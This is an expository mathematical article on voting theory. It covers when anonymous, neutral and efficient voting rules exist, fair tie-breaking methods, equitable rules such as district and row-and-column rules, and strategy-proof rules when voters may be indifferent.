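Moulin worked out in 1983 when this problem arises. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, state that an anonymous, neutral and efficient rule for n voters and m alternatives exists exactly when gcd(n, m!) = 1. Since the prime factors of m! are the primes up to m, this means that none of those primes divides n.

To see why the condition is necessary, take n = 6 voters and m = 4 alternatives, and suppose two voters submit abcd, two bcad and two cabd. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a turns each ballot into the next, and the last into the first. The number of voters submitting each ballot stays the same, so anonymity and neutrality rule out a, b and c as winners. Only d remains, but it is inefficient because everyone ranks it below a. The same construction, shown here for p = 3, works for any prime p that divides n and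 is no larger than m. We rotate p alternatives at the top of the ballots, keep the others in a fixed order below them, and give each of the p resulting ballots to n/p voters.

Now suppose that n has no prime factor less than or equal to m. Then the only symmetry of any profile is the trivial one, which changes no names. If a profile had another symmetry, repeating it a suitable number of times would give a symmetry that restores all the names after exactly p repetitions, for some prime p. This symmetry moves alternatives in cycles of length p, so p is at most m. It changes every ballot, because a strict ballot stays the same only if every alternative keeps its name. Repeating it therefore takes any ballot through p different ballots and back to the start. The symmetry leaves the tally unchanged, so the same number of voters must cast each of these p ballots. So p divides n, which contradicts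 the assumption.

We can then construct a rule by grouping profiles into classes, with two profiles in the same class if we can turn one into the other by exchanging ballots among voters and relabelling alternatives. In each class, we pick one profile, choose any efficient winner for it, and relabel that winner to get the winners for the other profiles. No profile can receive two different winners this way, because that would require a non-trivial symmetry.

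The initial choice need not be arbitrary. We could, for example, pick one of the tied winners under Borda's rule. Bubboloni and Gori show that if gcd(n, m!) = 1, every anonymous and neutral rule that allows ties has a tie-break that preserves both properties. The familiar Borda, Copeland, minimax and Kemeny rules can all produce ties unless there are two alternatives and an odd number of voters.

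### The condition without efficiency

*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) attributes the same gcd condition to Moulin but mistakenly leaves out efficiency. With two voters and three alternatives, gcd(2, 3!) = 2, but an anonymous and neutral rule exists. The table gives the winners under one such rule when one voter submits abc, and relabelling gives the winners at all other profiles.

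| The other voter's ballot | Non-trivial symmetry | Alternatives that can win | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | None | a, b, c | a |
| acb | Exchange b and c | a | a |
| bac | Exchange a and b | c | c |
| bca | None | a, b, c | b |
| cab | None | a, b, c | a |
| cba | Exchange a and c | b | b |

In the third row, c wins although both voters rank it last. Every anonymous and neutral rule must choose c here, because nothing in the ballots distinguishes a from b.

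Xia's paper gives both of Moulin's conditions. Without efficiency, an anonymous and neutral rule for n voters and m alternatives exists exactly when m cannot be written as a sum of divisors of n that are each greater than 1, with repeats allowed. For example, such a rule exists for two voters and three alternatives, because the only divisor of 2 greater than 1 is 2 itself, and 3 is not a sum of twos.

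To prove this, let s be the number of symmetries of a profile, including the trivial one. The symmetries turn any ballot into s different ballots, which equal numbers of voters must cast, so s divides n. Two alternatives belong to the same group if some symmetry turns one into the other. By the orbit-stabilizer theorem, the size of each group divides s, and therefore n. If no alternative can win, every group has at least two members, so m is a sum of divisors of n greater than 1.

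Conversely, if m is such a sum, we can divide the alternatives into groups of those sizes and rotate the names within every group at once. The names return to their starting positions after a number of steps equal to the least common multiple of the group sizes, which also divides n. We start from any ballot, collect the ballots this rotation produces, and give each to the same number of voters. Rotating the names then leaves the number of voters with each ballot unchanged but renames every alternative, so none can win.

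| Alternatives | An anonymous and neutral rule exists if n is | An efficient one exists if n is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | odd | odd |
| 3 | not a multiple of 3 | not a multiple of 2 or 3 |
| 4 | odd | not a multiple of 2 or 3 |
| 5 | not a multiple of 5 or 6 | not a multiple of 2, 3 or 5 |
| 6 | not a multiple of 2 or 3 | not a multiple of 2, 3 or 5 |

A group of 100 voters can have an anonymous and neutral rule for three alternatives but not for two or four. With three alternatives, the rule has to elect an inefficient alternative only if the voters split 50–50 between two ballots that differ just in the order of their top two alternatives, such as abc and bac. The loss of efficiency is therefore much less serious in a large group than in the two-voter example.

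The error may come from a related result. *Breaking ties in collective decision making* (2017) notes that the gcd condition is correct without assuming efficiency if the outcome is a full ranking instead of a single winner.

Many real elections let voters rank only some of the candidates, which makes the conflict harder to avoid. The 2021 Democratic primary for mayor of New York City had 13 candidates, and voters could rank up to five. Xia shows that no anonymous and neutral rule exists for such an election. Suppose every voter names only one candidate. Any number of voters from 30 up is a sum of sixes and sevens, so six candidates could tie at one vote total and the other seven at another. Every candidate then has the same support as at least one other, so an anonymous and neutral rule cannot choose any of them, even if the number of voters is prime.

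### A separate problem from manipulation

A group that meets Moulin's condition can still be vulnerable to strategic voting. With five voters and three alternatives, there are 252 possible tallies, which form 42 classes of six. We can choose any of the three alternatives in each class, so there are 3⁴², or about 10²⁰, anonymous and neutral rules. Bubboloni and Gori count 2²⁰ × 3¹⁴ of them, about five trillion, that are also efficient and never elect the same alternative when every voter's ranking is reversed. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, each of these rules has a profile at which some voter can manipulate it, since an efficient and anonymous rule has three possible winners and no dictator.

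Only two of the five trillion rules always choose a winner of Kemeny's rule, which finds the rankings that agree with the voters on the most pairwise comparisons and elects the alternatives at the top. The two differ only on the ballots abc, abc, cba, bca and cab, and on relabelled or reversed versions of them. Majorities of three to two prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Reversing all the ballots and then exchanging a and c restores the original tally, so b cannot win, because it would also win after the reversal. Bubboloni and Gori suggest that c may be more appropriate than a because a majority prefers c to a. But a majority also prefers b to c, so this argument is convincing only if we have already accepted the reason for excluding b.

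The conflict can also arise where manipulation is easy to prevent, as it does for quota rules with two voters.

### How often the conflict arises

With two alternatives, anonymity and neutrality conflict only when the vote is exactly tied. If n is even and each voter is equally likely to prefer either alternative, independently of the others, the probability of a tie is

C(n, n/2)/2ⁿ ≈ √(2/(πn))

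This is about 25% for 10 voters, 8% for 100 and 2.5% for 1,000. It falls slowly, since a group has to be a hundred times larger for ties to be ten times rarer. But a slight imbalance in support makes ties much less likely in a large electorate. With 10,000 voters, the probability is 0.8% if support is even and 0.1% if each voter has a 51% chance of preferring a.

The conflict is much rarer with three alternatives. With 99 voters, it arises only if the rankings abc, bca and cab have equal numbers of votes, and acb, cba and bac also have equal numbers among themselves. If all six rankings are equally likely, this happens in about one profile in 11,000.

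Common rules violate anonymity or neutrality far more often than necessary because they ignore information that could break a tie fairly. In the seven-voter plurality election with three ballots abc, three bac and one cba, a and b tie, and the alphabetical tie-break violates neutrality by electing a. But the profile has no non-trivial symmetry, and the last voter prefers b to a, which is a neutral reason to elect b.

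Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, proposes a tie-break along these lines. It uses the most popular ranking among those whose vote count no other ranking shares. In the example, abc and bac have three votes each, and the three rankings that nobody submitted have zero each. Only cba has a unique vote count, and it ranks b above a, so b wins.

Xia compares this method with two common ways to break ties, using a fixed order of the alternatives or letting a fixed voter decide. In the analysis, an adversary chooses a probability distribution for each voter from a permitted set, and the voters then draw their ballots independently. For many common rules, the worst-case probability of violating anonymity or neutrality falls like n^(−1/2) with the common tie-breaks, but like n^(−m!/4) with Xia's. For three alternatives, the second rate is n^(−3/2), because the method fails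 only if each of the six rankings has the same number of votes as another. This typically requires three separate coincidences, each with a probability of order n^(−1/2).

### Tie-breaks that are as fair as possible

A stronger goal is a rule that satisfies both anonymity and neutrality wherever any rule could. In *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, Xia starts from any anonymous and neutral rule that allows ties. A profile is problematic if, for each tied winner, some renaming of the alternatives changes that winner's name but leaves the same collection of ballots. A most equitable refinement always chooses one of the tied winners, and satisfies both requirements at every profile that is not problematic. Xia proves that such a refinement always exists. It has the lowest possible chance of a violation under any distribution of ballots, so we don't need to know how people are likely to vote to choose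 it.

The method first relabels the alternatives to put each profile into a standard form that does not depend on their original names. In the seven-voter election, the ballots in alphabetical order are abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba, with 3, 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1 votes. We choose the relabelling that puts as many votes as possible on the first ballot, then on the second, and so on. In this election, that means exchanging a and b, which gives 3, 0, 3, 0, 1 and 0. We then elect the tied alternative whose new name comes first in the alphabet. Here that is b, which has been renamed a. If the voters had submitted the same ballots with a and b exchanged, the standard form would have been the same and a would have won, as neutrality requires.

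A computer can find the standard form by trying one relabelling for each of the most popular ballots, because the standard form always turns one of those ballots into the alphabetical one. This avoids trying all m! relabellings, of which there are over six billion for 13 alternatives.

Whether a profile is problematic depends on the rule that produced the tie. In one of Xia's examples, ten voters use the veto rule, which elects the alternative that the fewest voters rank last:

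| Ballot | acbde | bcade | cabed | cbaed | dabec | dbaec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Nobody ranks a or b last, so they tie. Swapping them leaves the tally unchanged, so no fair choice between them is possible. However, the swap doesn't rename c, and four voters rank c first. The group could therefore treat everyone equally by electing c if it gave up the veto rule.

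Equal treatment does not guarantee a good reason for the result. The standard form is fair to all the candidates, but a losing candidate may not accept the alphabetical order of the new names as a good reason for losing. The 2020 method is easier to defend to voters, because the ranking it uses to break the tie is usually one that some of them hold.

Xia (2024), in *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules*, adds a check that voters can see. The procedure outputs the winner and whether both requirements are satisfied at that profile. If they are not, no rule could have satisfied them there. The check is quick to compute for full rankings but can be harder for other ballots. If each voter approves exactly two alternatives, for example, the profile can be drawn as a network with alternatives as points and ballots as lines, and finding the profile's symmetries means finding the network's. Xia proves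 that deciding whether a fair choice exists is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. The best known algorithm for graph isomorphism is slower than polynomial time, though researchers generally consider it efficient.

### What practical tie-breaks give up

Feys develops a general theory of tie-breaking that also covers chess tournaments and sports leagues. Players correspond to candidates, so what Feys calls anonymity is neutrality in voting. The main theorem is that no neutral procedure can always produce a strict ranking if even one possible set of results has a symmetry that maps one player to another.

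Feys considers this stronger than Moulin's result because no choice of the numbers of voters and alternatives can avoid it. But the theorem applies only if such a symmetric case can occur, and Feys finds one by including an election in which nobody votes. If there are always exactly five voters and three alternatives, no such case exists. A favourable choice of numbers is ruled out only when the number of voters can vary, since a rule for three alternatives that works with five voters must then also work with six. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) likewise notes that no rule for a variable electorate is both anonymous and neutral.

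Feys also shows how far ballots can break a tie. Suppose two voters submit each of the rankings abcd, bacd, abdc and badc. Symmetries can exchange a with b and c with d, but cannot exchange a or b with c or d. The ballots therefore distinguish the pair a and b from the pair c and d, but not a from b or c from d. A final ranking that keeps each pair together requires choosing an order for the pairs and an order within each, which gives eight possibilities.

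Feys says that none of the eight rankings is more justified than the others. This seems wrong for an election, because all eight voters rank a and b above c and d. Efficiency rules out the four rankings that put c or d first, so only the order within each pair is arbitrary. Symmetry can show that a rule has no fair way to separate two alternatives, but when the rule can separate them, we still need the voters' preferences to decide which should win.

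When the ballots cannot break a tie fairly, any method of settling it has to give something up.

| Tie-break | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| A fixed order, such as the alphabet or the candidates' ages | Neutrality |
| The status quo wins | Neutrality |
| The chair has a casting vote | Anonymity |
| A coin toss | A winner that depends only on the ballots |
| A second vote or a playoff | A winner that depends only on the original ballots |
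| Leaving the tie unresolved | A single winner |

For two alternatives, Nakada and colleagues compare giving one voter a casting vote with keeping the status quo in a tie, as legislatures do. Their standard is that a rule should always give at least one voter a better than even chance of getting their way. If the number of voters is even, majority rule with a casting vote meets this standard, but no anonymous rule does. Suppose a committee of ten always splits five to five, and chance decides who is on which side. If the status quo wins ties, every member gets their way half of the time. If the chair has a casting vote, the chair always gets their way and the other nine do so only four ninths of the time. Because the casting vote meets the standard by helping one person and leaving everyone else worse off, meeting it is a poor reason to prefer the casting vote.

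With three or more alternatives, a group should try a neutral and anonymous tie-break before it turns to a fixed order or a casting vote, because the rest of the information on the ballots can settle most ties fairly. With only two, the ballots contain nothing more that could break a tie, so an even-numbered group that must decide from them alone has to give up full equality among the voters or between the alternatives. *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (2026) shows that, for most even numbers of voters, such a group can still give its members equal influence in a weaker sense.

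## Weaker forms of equality among voters

Anonymity requires that exchanging ballots between voters never changes the winner. Elections by district violate it, even when the districts are equal and no voter is obviously privileged. May used "anonymity" and "equality" for the same condition. Bartholdi and colleagues separate the two, and their weaker condition of equality admits many more rules, including some that settle an evenly split vote. As before, there are two alternatives, a and b, and ballots are strict.

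### The same role for every voter

Suppose nine voters form three districts, {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}. Each district chooses a representative by majority, and the representatives then choose between a and b by majority. If voters 1 to 5 support a and the others support b, a wins the first two districts and the election. If voters 5 and 9 exchange ballots, a still has five supporters but wins only the first district, so b wins. The rule is therefore not anonymous.

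However, we can exchange voters 1 and 2 in every profile without changing any result, because they share a district. We can also exchange the first district with the second, which puts voter 1 in voter 4's place. A rule is equitable if, for any two voters v and w, some permutation of all the voters sends v to w and leaves the winner unchanged at every profile. We call such a permutation a symmetry of the rule, whereas the symmetries in the previous section belonged to a single profile and renamed alternatives. The district rule has only 1,296 symmetries, out of 362,880 permutations of nine voters, but it is equitable because they include one that sends any given voter to any other. A dictatorship is not equitable, because every symmetry leaves the dictator in the same place.

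Bartholdi and colleagues explain the difference in terms of roles. People usually write a rule before they know who will vote under it, so the rule describes roles, such as "chair" or "member of the second district", and someone later assigns voters to them. A rule is anonymous exactly when all assignments give the same results. It is equitable exactly when any voter can be moved to any other role and everyone else reassigned so that every profile has the same winner as before. Voters under an equitable rule have no reason to prefer one role to another, but they may care who fills the other roles, such as those in their own district.

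Before the condition had its current name, Packel called it equipotency in *Transitive permutation groups and equipotent voting rules* and noted that majority rule is no longer the only rule that satisfies May's conditions if equipotency replaces anonymity.

Voters with equal roles have equal influence. If all votes are independent and equally likely to go either way, a voter in the example is decisive when the other two members of the district disagree and the other two districts also disagree. This happens a quarter of the time, so the outcome matches each voter's vote with probability 62.5%, compared with 63.7% under simple majority.

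### How few voters can win

Under the district rule, four of the nine voters can win if they make up two of the three voters in each of two districts. In a large electorate with many equal districts, the minimum is about a quarter of the voters. Adding more tiers reduces this minimum further. If 81 voters form groups of three, which form larger groups of three, and so on, 16 voters can win by securing two out of three places at each of the four levels. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that dividing by three at every level gives the smallest winning coalitions of any equitable hierarchy of this kind, with about n^0.63 voters.

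Under other equitable rules, even fewer voters can decide the outcome. Suppose 100 academics are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, where each row is a department and each column is a university-wide committee. If every member of some department and every member of some committee support the same alternative, it wins. Otherwise the majority decides. Two opposing groups can't both meet this condition, because every row crosses every column. The rule is equitable because we can reorder the rows and columns to move any voter to any position. One row and one column together contain 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 voters, who can therefore defeat the other 81.

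This construction works best when n is a perfect square. For any n, Bartholdi and colleagues prove that some equitable, neutral and positively responsive rule has winning coalitions of 2⌈√n⌉ − 1 voters, where ⌈√n⌉ is √n rounded up. They seat the voters in a circle and compare the longest run of adjacent voters supporting each alternative. The alternative with the longer run wins, and the majority decides if the runs are equal. Rotating the voters around the circle never changes the result, so the rule is equitable.

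With 100 voters, a winning coalition can consist of ten neighbours and every tenth voter around the rest of the circle, again 19 in all. The gaps between them contain only nine voters each, so no opposing run can reach ten. (Bartholdi and colleagues actually send every tie for the longest run to a majority vote. Their proof needs the version given here, in which a side that holds all the tied runs wins outright.)

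They also show that every winning coalition of an equitable rule, meaning one that can secure either alternative, has at least √n members. Let S be a winning coalition. Any symmetry carries S to a winning coalition, which must share a voter with S, since otherwise the two could secure different alternatives at once. So every symmetry sends some member of S to a member of S. A randomly chosen symmetry is equally likely to send a given voter to any of the n places, so each ordered pair of members accounts for 1/n of the symmetries. The |S|² pairs must together account for all the symmetries, so |S|² is at least n.

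| Voters | No equitable rule allows fewer than | Some equitable rule allows | Majority rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 19 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 199 | 5,001 |
| 140 million | 11,833 | 23,665 | 70,000,001 |

The bound does not apply to coalitions that can secure only one of the alternatives. For example, if the quota for a is one, any single voter can secure a, although the rule is equitable.

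### Equal roles for pairs and larger groups

Under the district rule, two voters in the same district can together decide its seat, but two voters in different districts cannot be sure of winning either seat. A stronger condition rules out such differences between pairs. A rule is k-equitable if its symmetries can carry any ordered list of k voters to any other. This is equity when k = 1 and anonymity when k = n. The district rule is not 2-equitable, because no symmetry can carry voters 1 and 2, who share a district, to the places of voters 1 and 4, who do not. The row-and-column rule is not 2-equitable either, for a similar reason.

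For almost every n, majority rule is the only 2-equitable rule that is neutral and positively responsive. "Almost every" means that the share of exceptions among the numbers up to n tends to zero as n grows. The proof uses a 1982 theorem about permutations, which implies that for almost every n, the symmetries of a 2-equitable rule include all even permutations of the voters. No coalition with less than half of the voters can then win, because an even permutation would carry it to a disjoint coalition that would also have to win. May's theorem therefore still holds when anonymity is weakened to symmetry under even permutations.

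Seven is one of the exceptions. Under one rule for voters numbered 1 to 7, an alternative wins if every member of one of these groups supports it: 124, 235, 346, 457, 156, 267 or 137. Any two groups share exactly one voter, and however the seven people vote, at least one group is unanimous. This rule is 2-equitable, yet three voters can defeat the other four, and three is the smallest number that the √n bound allows. There are infinitely many such exceptions, and the bound on their share, 3/ln n, falls slowly as n grows.

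Bartholdi and colleagues show that 6-equity leaves only majority rule for every n, and that 4-equity is enough when n exceeds 24. These results depend on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of papers. Harper (2026), in *Permutation groups, derangements and connections*, notes that mathematicians announced a complete computer-checked version of the proof in October 2026.

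The theorems make a good case for majority rule, since 2-equity, the equal treatment of pairs of voters, is a much weaker assumption than anonymity. But someone who accepts districts already accepts that it matters which voters are grouped together, and so has little reason to accept 2-equity.

### Breaking ties with an even number of voters

When n is even, no anonymous and neutral rule can settle an evenly split vote, but an equitable and neutral rule sometimes can. *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* gives an example for six voters that is known as Icos. An alternative with four or more supporters wins. If the vote splits three to three, the winning side is the one that appears in this list:

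123, 134, 145, 156, 126, 235, 245, 246, 346, 356

The 20 possible triples form ten pairs of opposing sides, such as 123 and 456. The list contains exactly one triple from each pair, so the rule always picks a winner and is neutral. It is also strategy-proof, because an extra supporter turns a triple into a group of four, which always wins.

Two relabellings show that all the voters have the same role. The first, (2 3 4 5 6), leaves voter 1 in place, moves voters 2 to 5 up by one and sends voter 6 to voter 2's place. It turns 123 into 134, 134 into 145, and so on, so the complete list stays the same. The second, (1 2)(4 5), exchanges voter 1 with 2 and voter 4 with 5, and also preserves the list. Repeating the first can carry any of voters 2 to 6 to the place of any other, and the second connects them with voter 1. Because the first keeps voter 1 in place, the rule is even 2-equitable.

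The name refers to the icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. If each voter is assigned a different pair of opposite corners, each face corresponds to a triple of voters. Opposite faces correspond to the same triple, so the 20 faces give ten triples.

The rule is not anonymous. If only voters 1, 2 and 3 support a, a wins, but if voters 3 and 4 exchange ballots, a's supporters are voters 1, 2 and 4, who lose to voters 3, 5 and 6. Still, the rule gives voters more equal power than a casting vote does. If votes are random, each voter gets their way 65.6% of the time. If a chair breaks ties instead, the chair gets their way 81.3% of the time and each of the other five 62.5%.

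No such rule exists when n is a power of two. At an even split, neutrality makes exactly one of the two halves win, so half of all coalitions of size n/2 are winning. If all voters have the same role, each belongs to the same number of these coalitions. Each coalition contains half of the voters, so that number must be

C(n, n/2)/4

For six voters this is 20/4 = 5, and each voter belongs to five winning triples. But if n is a power of two, the result is not a whole number. With four voters, for example, each would have to belong to 6/4 = 1.5 winning pairs. In general, when n is a power of two, n! contains n/2 + n/4 + … + 1 = n − 1 factors of two, and (n/2)! contains n/2 − 1. Therefore C(n, n/2) = n!/((n/2)!)² contains (n − 1) − 2(n/2 − 1) = 1 factor of two and cannot be a multiple of four.

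Isbell's *Homogeneous games. II* (1960) studied which other even numbers work. No symmetry of a neutral rule can exchange two opposing halves of the electorate, because it would turn a winning half into a losing one. A permutation can exchange two such halves exactly when all its cycles have even length, since we can then assign the voters in each cycle alternately to the two halves.

Conversely, suppose a group of permutations can move any voter to any other voter's place and contains no permutation of this kind. We can let the larger side win when the vote is uneven, and choose winners for the even splits one at a time. Each choice also determines the winner for every split that the permutations can produce from that one, and the choices never conflict. An equitable, neutral rule without ties therefore exists exactly when such a group does.

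Cameron, Ellis and Raynaud (2018), in *Smallest cyclically covering subspaces of F_qⁿ, and lower bounds in Isbell's conjecture*, construct suitable groups for 2b and 4b voters whenever b is odd and greater than three. They also cite a proof that no suitable group exists for 12, 24, 48 or any further doubling. Isbell conjectured that if we keep doubling any odd number of voters, such rules eventually stop existing. *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* calls the conjecture a famous open problem.

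| Even number of voters | Can all have the same role, without ties? | Can all have equal influence, without ties? |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | No | No |
| 12, 24 | No | Yes |
| 6, 10, 14, 18, 20, 22 | Yes | Yes |

The last column uses a weaker standard, which *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* calls unbiasedness. If all voters independently support a with the same probability, they must be equally likely to be decisive, whatever that probability is. A rule can meet this standard unless the number of voters is a power of two greater than one. If we require equal influence only when the probability is one half, a rule can meet the standard unless there are 2, 4 or 8 voters.

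For twelve voters, the paper's construction seats eleven in a circle and leaves the twelfth outside. The eleven contain 462 groups of five, which form 42 families of eleven groups each. Two groups belong to the same family if rotating the circle turns one into the other. The construction uses any 21 of these families. If the vote splits six to six, the twelfth voter's side wins exactly when its other five members form a group from one of the chosen families. Each of the twelve voters then belongs to 231 winning groups of six, so they all have the same influence, although they cannot all have the same role.

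### What small groups can do

The equitable rules described here are strategy-proof when they always pick a winner, because an extra supporter never makes an alternative lose. A group whose members all want the same alternative also cannot gain by misreporting, but a small group may be able to win by voting honestly. Under the row-and-column rule, someone who wants to guarantee victory by buying votes has to pay 19 people, compared with 51 under majority rule.

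Bartholdi and colleagues reply that a group of this size is powerful under majority rule too. If 19 of 100 voters support a and the other 81 vote at random, a wins a simple majority about 98% of the time. Their point holds for close elections, but not when the 81 firmly oppose a. Under the row-and-column rule, however, the 19 must fill one complete row and one complete column, which rarely happens by chance. If all 100 vote at random, the rule overrides the majority in fewer than one profile in 2,600. The danger therefore comes mainly from groups that organize in advance.

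Equity does not require a group to accept this danger. Whenever an even-numbered group has an equitable, neutral rule without ties, it also has one that follows the majority and uses special coalitions only to decide even splits. A group of 100 voters has such a rule, since 100 is four times 25.

In *On the manipulability of equitable voting rules*, Kivinen (2023) studies pairwise equity, another weakening of anonymity, which requires certain permutations of the voters to preserve the outcome. Kivinen shows that, under mild conditions, a pairwise equitable rule is anonymous exactly when it satisfies stronger forms of group strategy-proofness, in which voters may have different beliefs about one another.

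A trade under the district rule shows how different beliefs can matter. Voter 4 prefers a, voter 7 prefers b, and they consider casting each other's ballots.

| | First district | Voters 5 and 6 | Voters 8 and 9 | Winner if both are honest | Winner if they trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What voter 4 expects | a | Both for b | Split | b | a |
| What voter 7 expects | b | Split | Both for a | a | b |

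Each voter expects their own district to be lost and the other's to be close, so both expect to gain from the trade and have a reason to misreport, although they can't both be right. The trade could never change the outcome under an anonymous rule. Its appeal to both voters does not contradict the earlier result about groups, which covers only lies that benefit every member at the same profile.

A mapmaker can also manipulate district boundaries. Suppose four of the nine voters support a. There are 280 ways to divide the voters into three districts of three, and a wins in exactly 60 of them. The rule is equitable under all 280 maps, so requiring equity does not prevent a mapmaker who knows how people will vote from choosing one of the 60.

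Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledge that districts are open to gerrymandering but treat manipulability as separate from equity. Their own account of roles makes that separation hard to maintain. Drawing a map assigns voters to roles, and the assignment can change the outcome unless the rule is anonymous. An equitable rule that is not anonymous therefore needs some protection against whoever makes the assignment.

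If a small committee draws lots for its numbers before anyone knows the question, nobody can choose the numbering to favour one side. The six-voter rule has 12 distinct versions, depending on who receives which number, and for any given three-to-three split, each side wins under six of them. Once the committee has drawn its numbers, the ballots alone determine every winner. Political districts are harder to protect from this kind of manipulation, because where people live often reveals how they will vote.

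## Voters who are indifferent between the two alternatives

So far, except in May's theorem, every ballot between two alternatives had to favour either a or b. But many people have no preference, and some abstain or hand in a blank ballot. We now allow a third ballot, which ranks a and b as equal. The rule must still pick exactly one winner, unless we say that it may declare a tie.

### Strategy-proofness means that staying at home never pays

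An indifferent voter cannot gain by misreporting, because both results are equally good for them. Strategy-proofness therefore only requires that voters with a preference, whom we call decided voters, cannot gain by misreporting. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when, with all other ballots fixed, changing one voter's ballot from b to indifference, or from indifference to a, never changes the winner from a to b.

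*On Strategy-proof Social Choice between Two Alternatives* (Lahiri and Pramanik, 2017) shows that we need to check only whether a decided voter can gain by claiming to be indifferent. Suppose that, with the other votes fixed, a vote for b would elect a and a vote for a would elect b. If claiming indifference would elect a, a voter who prefers a can gain by doing so, and if it would elect b, a voter who prefers b can. So whenever a voter could gain by voting for the wrong side, a voter with one of the two preferences could also gain by feigning indifference. If a rule treats abstention as indifference, it is therefore strategy-proof exactly when no decided voter can gain by abstaining.

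Some referendums fail this test because they require a minimum turnout. Suppose 11 people may vote, and a wins only if it gets more votes than b and at least six people take part. If five people vote for a and nobody else votes, b wins. If someone who prefers b then votes for it, turnout reaches six and a wins by five to one, so that person does better by abstaining. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if a majority of those entitled to vote take part, and opponents of repeal have often urged people to abstain.

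### Onto rules can be inefficient

With strict ballots, every onto, strategy-proof rule is efficient, but such a rule can be inefficient when voters may be indifferent. Suppose b is the status quo and wins unless everyone prefers a. This rule is onto, and it is strategy-proof because extra support for a never makes a lose. But if ten of 11 voters prefer a and one is indifferent, b wins although nobody prefers it. If each of the 11 voters independently prefers a with probability 90% and is otherwise indifferent, b wins about 69% of the time.

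As with strict ballots, an alternative that can win must win when every voter prefers it. If both alternatives can win, the rule can therefore choose one that is worse for some voters and better for none only when other voters are indifferent.

Larsson and Svensson (2006) characterized the strategy-proof rules that are also efficient, which Lahiri and Pramanik describe as voting by extended committees. Such a rule has a separate family of winning coalitions for every possible set of decided voters, and a fixed winner for the profile where nobody is decided. Within each non-empty set, the coalition of all decided voters wins, the empty coalition loses, and adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. Two further conditions apply when a voter becomes indifferent. If an opponent of alternative a becomes indifferent, any coalition that could secure a still can. If a supporter of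 a becomes indifferent, the remaining supporters can win only if they could win with that supporter's help.

Under one such rule, voter 1 chooses the winner. If voter 1 is indifferent, voter 2 chooses, and so on down the list. If everyone is indifferent, a wins. A rule that elects a unless voter 1 prefers b is also strategy-proof, but it is inefficient because a wins when voter 1 is indifferent and everyone else prefers b.

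Lahiri and Pramanik extend the characterization to all onto, strategy-proof rules. They add a family of coalitions. If every member of a coalition in this family is indifferent, the rule elects a default alternative, whatever the other voters prefer. Under the rule that elects a unless voter 1 prefers b, every coalition that includes voter 1 belongs to the family. For an efficient rule, the family contains only the coalition of all voters.

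The default also constrains the other families of coalitions. Suppose the default is a, and it would take effect if one more voter, i, were indifferent. Then a must also win if i prefers it, because i could otherwise get a by pretending to be indifferent. Lahiri and Pramanik admit that these rules are not simple to describe.

With two voters, there are 20 strategy-proof rules, of which 18 are onto and eight are efficient. Efficiency determines the winner at six of the nine profiles. We can choose the winner freely at the other three, which are the profile where both voters are indifferent and the two where they have opposite preferences, so there are 2³ = 8 efficient rules. With three voters, allowing indifference raises the number of strategy-proof rules from 20 to 980.

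### Extended quota rules

Anonymity again makes the list much shorter. Under an ordinary quota rule, both alternatives may miss their quotas when some voters are indifferent. Basile and colleagues then apply another quota, and continue until one of them decides. An extended quota rule works as follows:

1. Take the first quota, k. If at least k voters prefer a, a wins. If at least n + 1 − k voters prefer b, b wins.
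2. If neither alternative has enough support, do the same with the next quota in the sequence.
3. End the sequence with 0 or n + 1. A quota of 0 elects a, which then needs no votes, and a quota of n + 1 elects b for the same reason.

The two alternatives can never both reach the same quota, because together they would need n + 1 supporters. The rule is also strategy-proof. Suppose a wins at some quota and a voter then moves towards a. Alternative a still reaches that quota and b still misses all the earlier ones, so a wins at that quota or an earlier one. The same argument applies to b. Basile and colleagues prove that every anonymous, strategy-proof rule has this form.

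Their example has 11 voters and the sequence (5, 2, 12). Under the first quota, a needs five supporters to win and b needs seven. Under the second, a needs two and b needs ten. If neither quota decides the outcome, b wins.

| Prefer a | Prefer b | Indifferent | Quota that decides | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 5 | a |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 5 | b |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | a |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | a |
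| 1 | 5 | 5 | 12 | b |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 12 | b |

Put simply, a wins exactly when at least two voters prefer it and at most six prefer b. The rule resembles a procedure in which a motion needs a proposer and a seconder, and seven objectors can block it. It is inefficient because, in the last row, b wins although the only voter with a preference prefers a.

Different sequences can describe the same rule. Adding a quota of 7 to get (5, 2, 7, 12) does not change the rule, because we reach the 7 only when a has fewer than two supporters, so the new quota can elect only b, which would win anyway. Every onto rule of this kind has exactly one shortest sequence, whose quotas move alternately above and below all the earlier ones.

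Majority rule needs a long sequence, which Basile, Rao and Rao (2022), in *Binary strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference*, write using every quota from 1 to n. With five voters and ties going to b, the sequence is (3, 4, 2, 5, 1, 6). If two voters prefer a, two prefer b and one is indifferent, neither alternative wins at the quota of 3, but b wins at the quota of 4, where it needs only two votes.

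### Counting the rules on a grid

When voters may be indifferent, there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ anonymous, strategy-proof rules for n voters, compared with n + 2 for strict ballots. *Geometry of anonymous binary social choices that are strategy-proof* (Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao, 2020) shows why by placing every profile on a grid according to how many voters prefer each alternative. An anonymous rule assigns a winner to each point. The grid below shows majority rule for four voters, with ties going to b.

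| | 0 prefer a | 1 prefers a | 2 prefer a | 3 prefer a | 4 prefer a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4 prefer b** | b | | | | |
| **3 prefer b** | b | b | | | |
| **2 prefer b** | b | b | b | | |
| **1 prefers b** | b | b | a | a | |
| **0 prefer b** | b | a | a | a | a |

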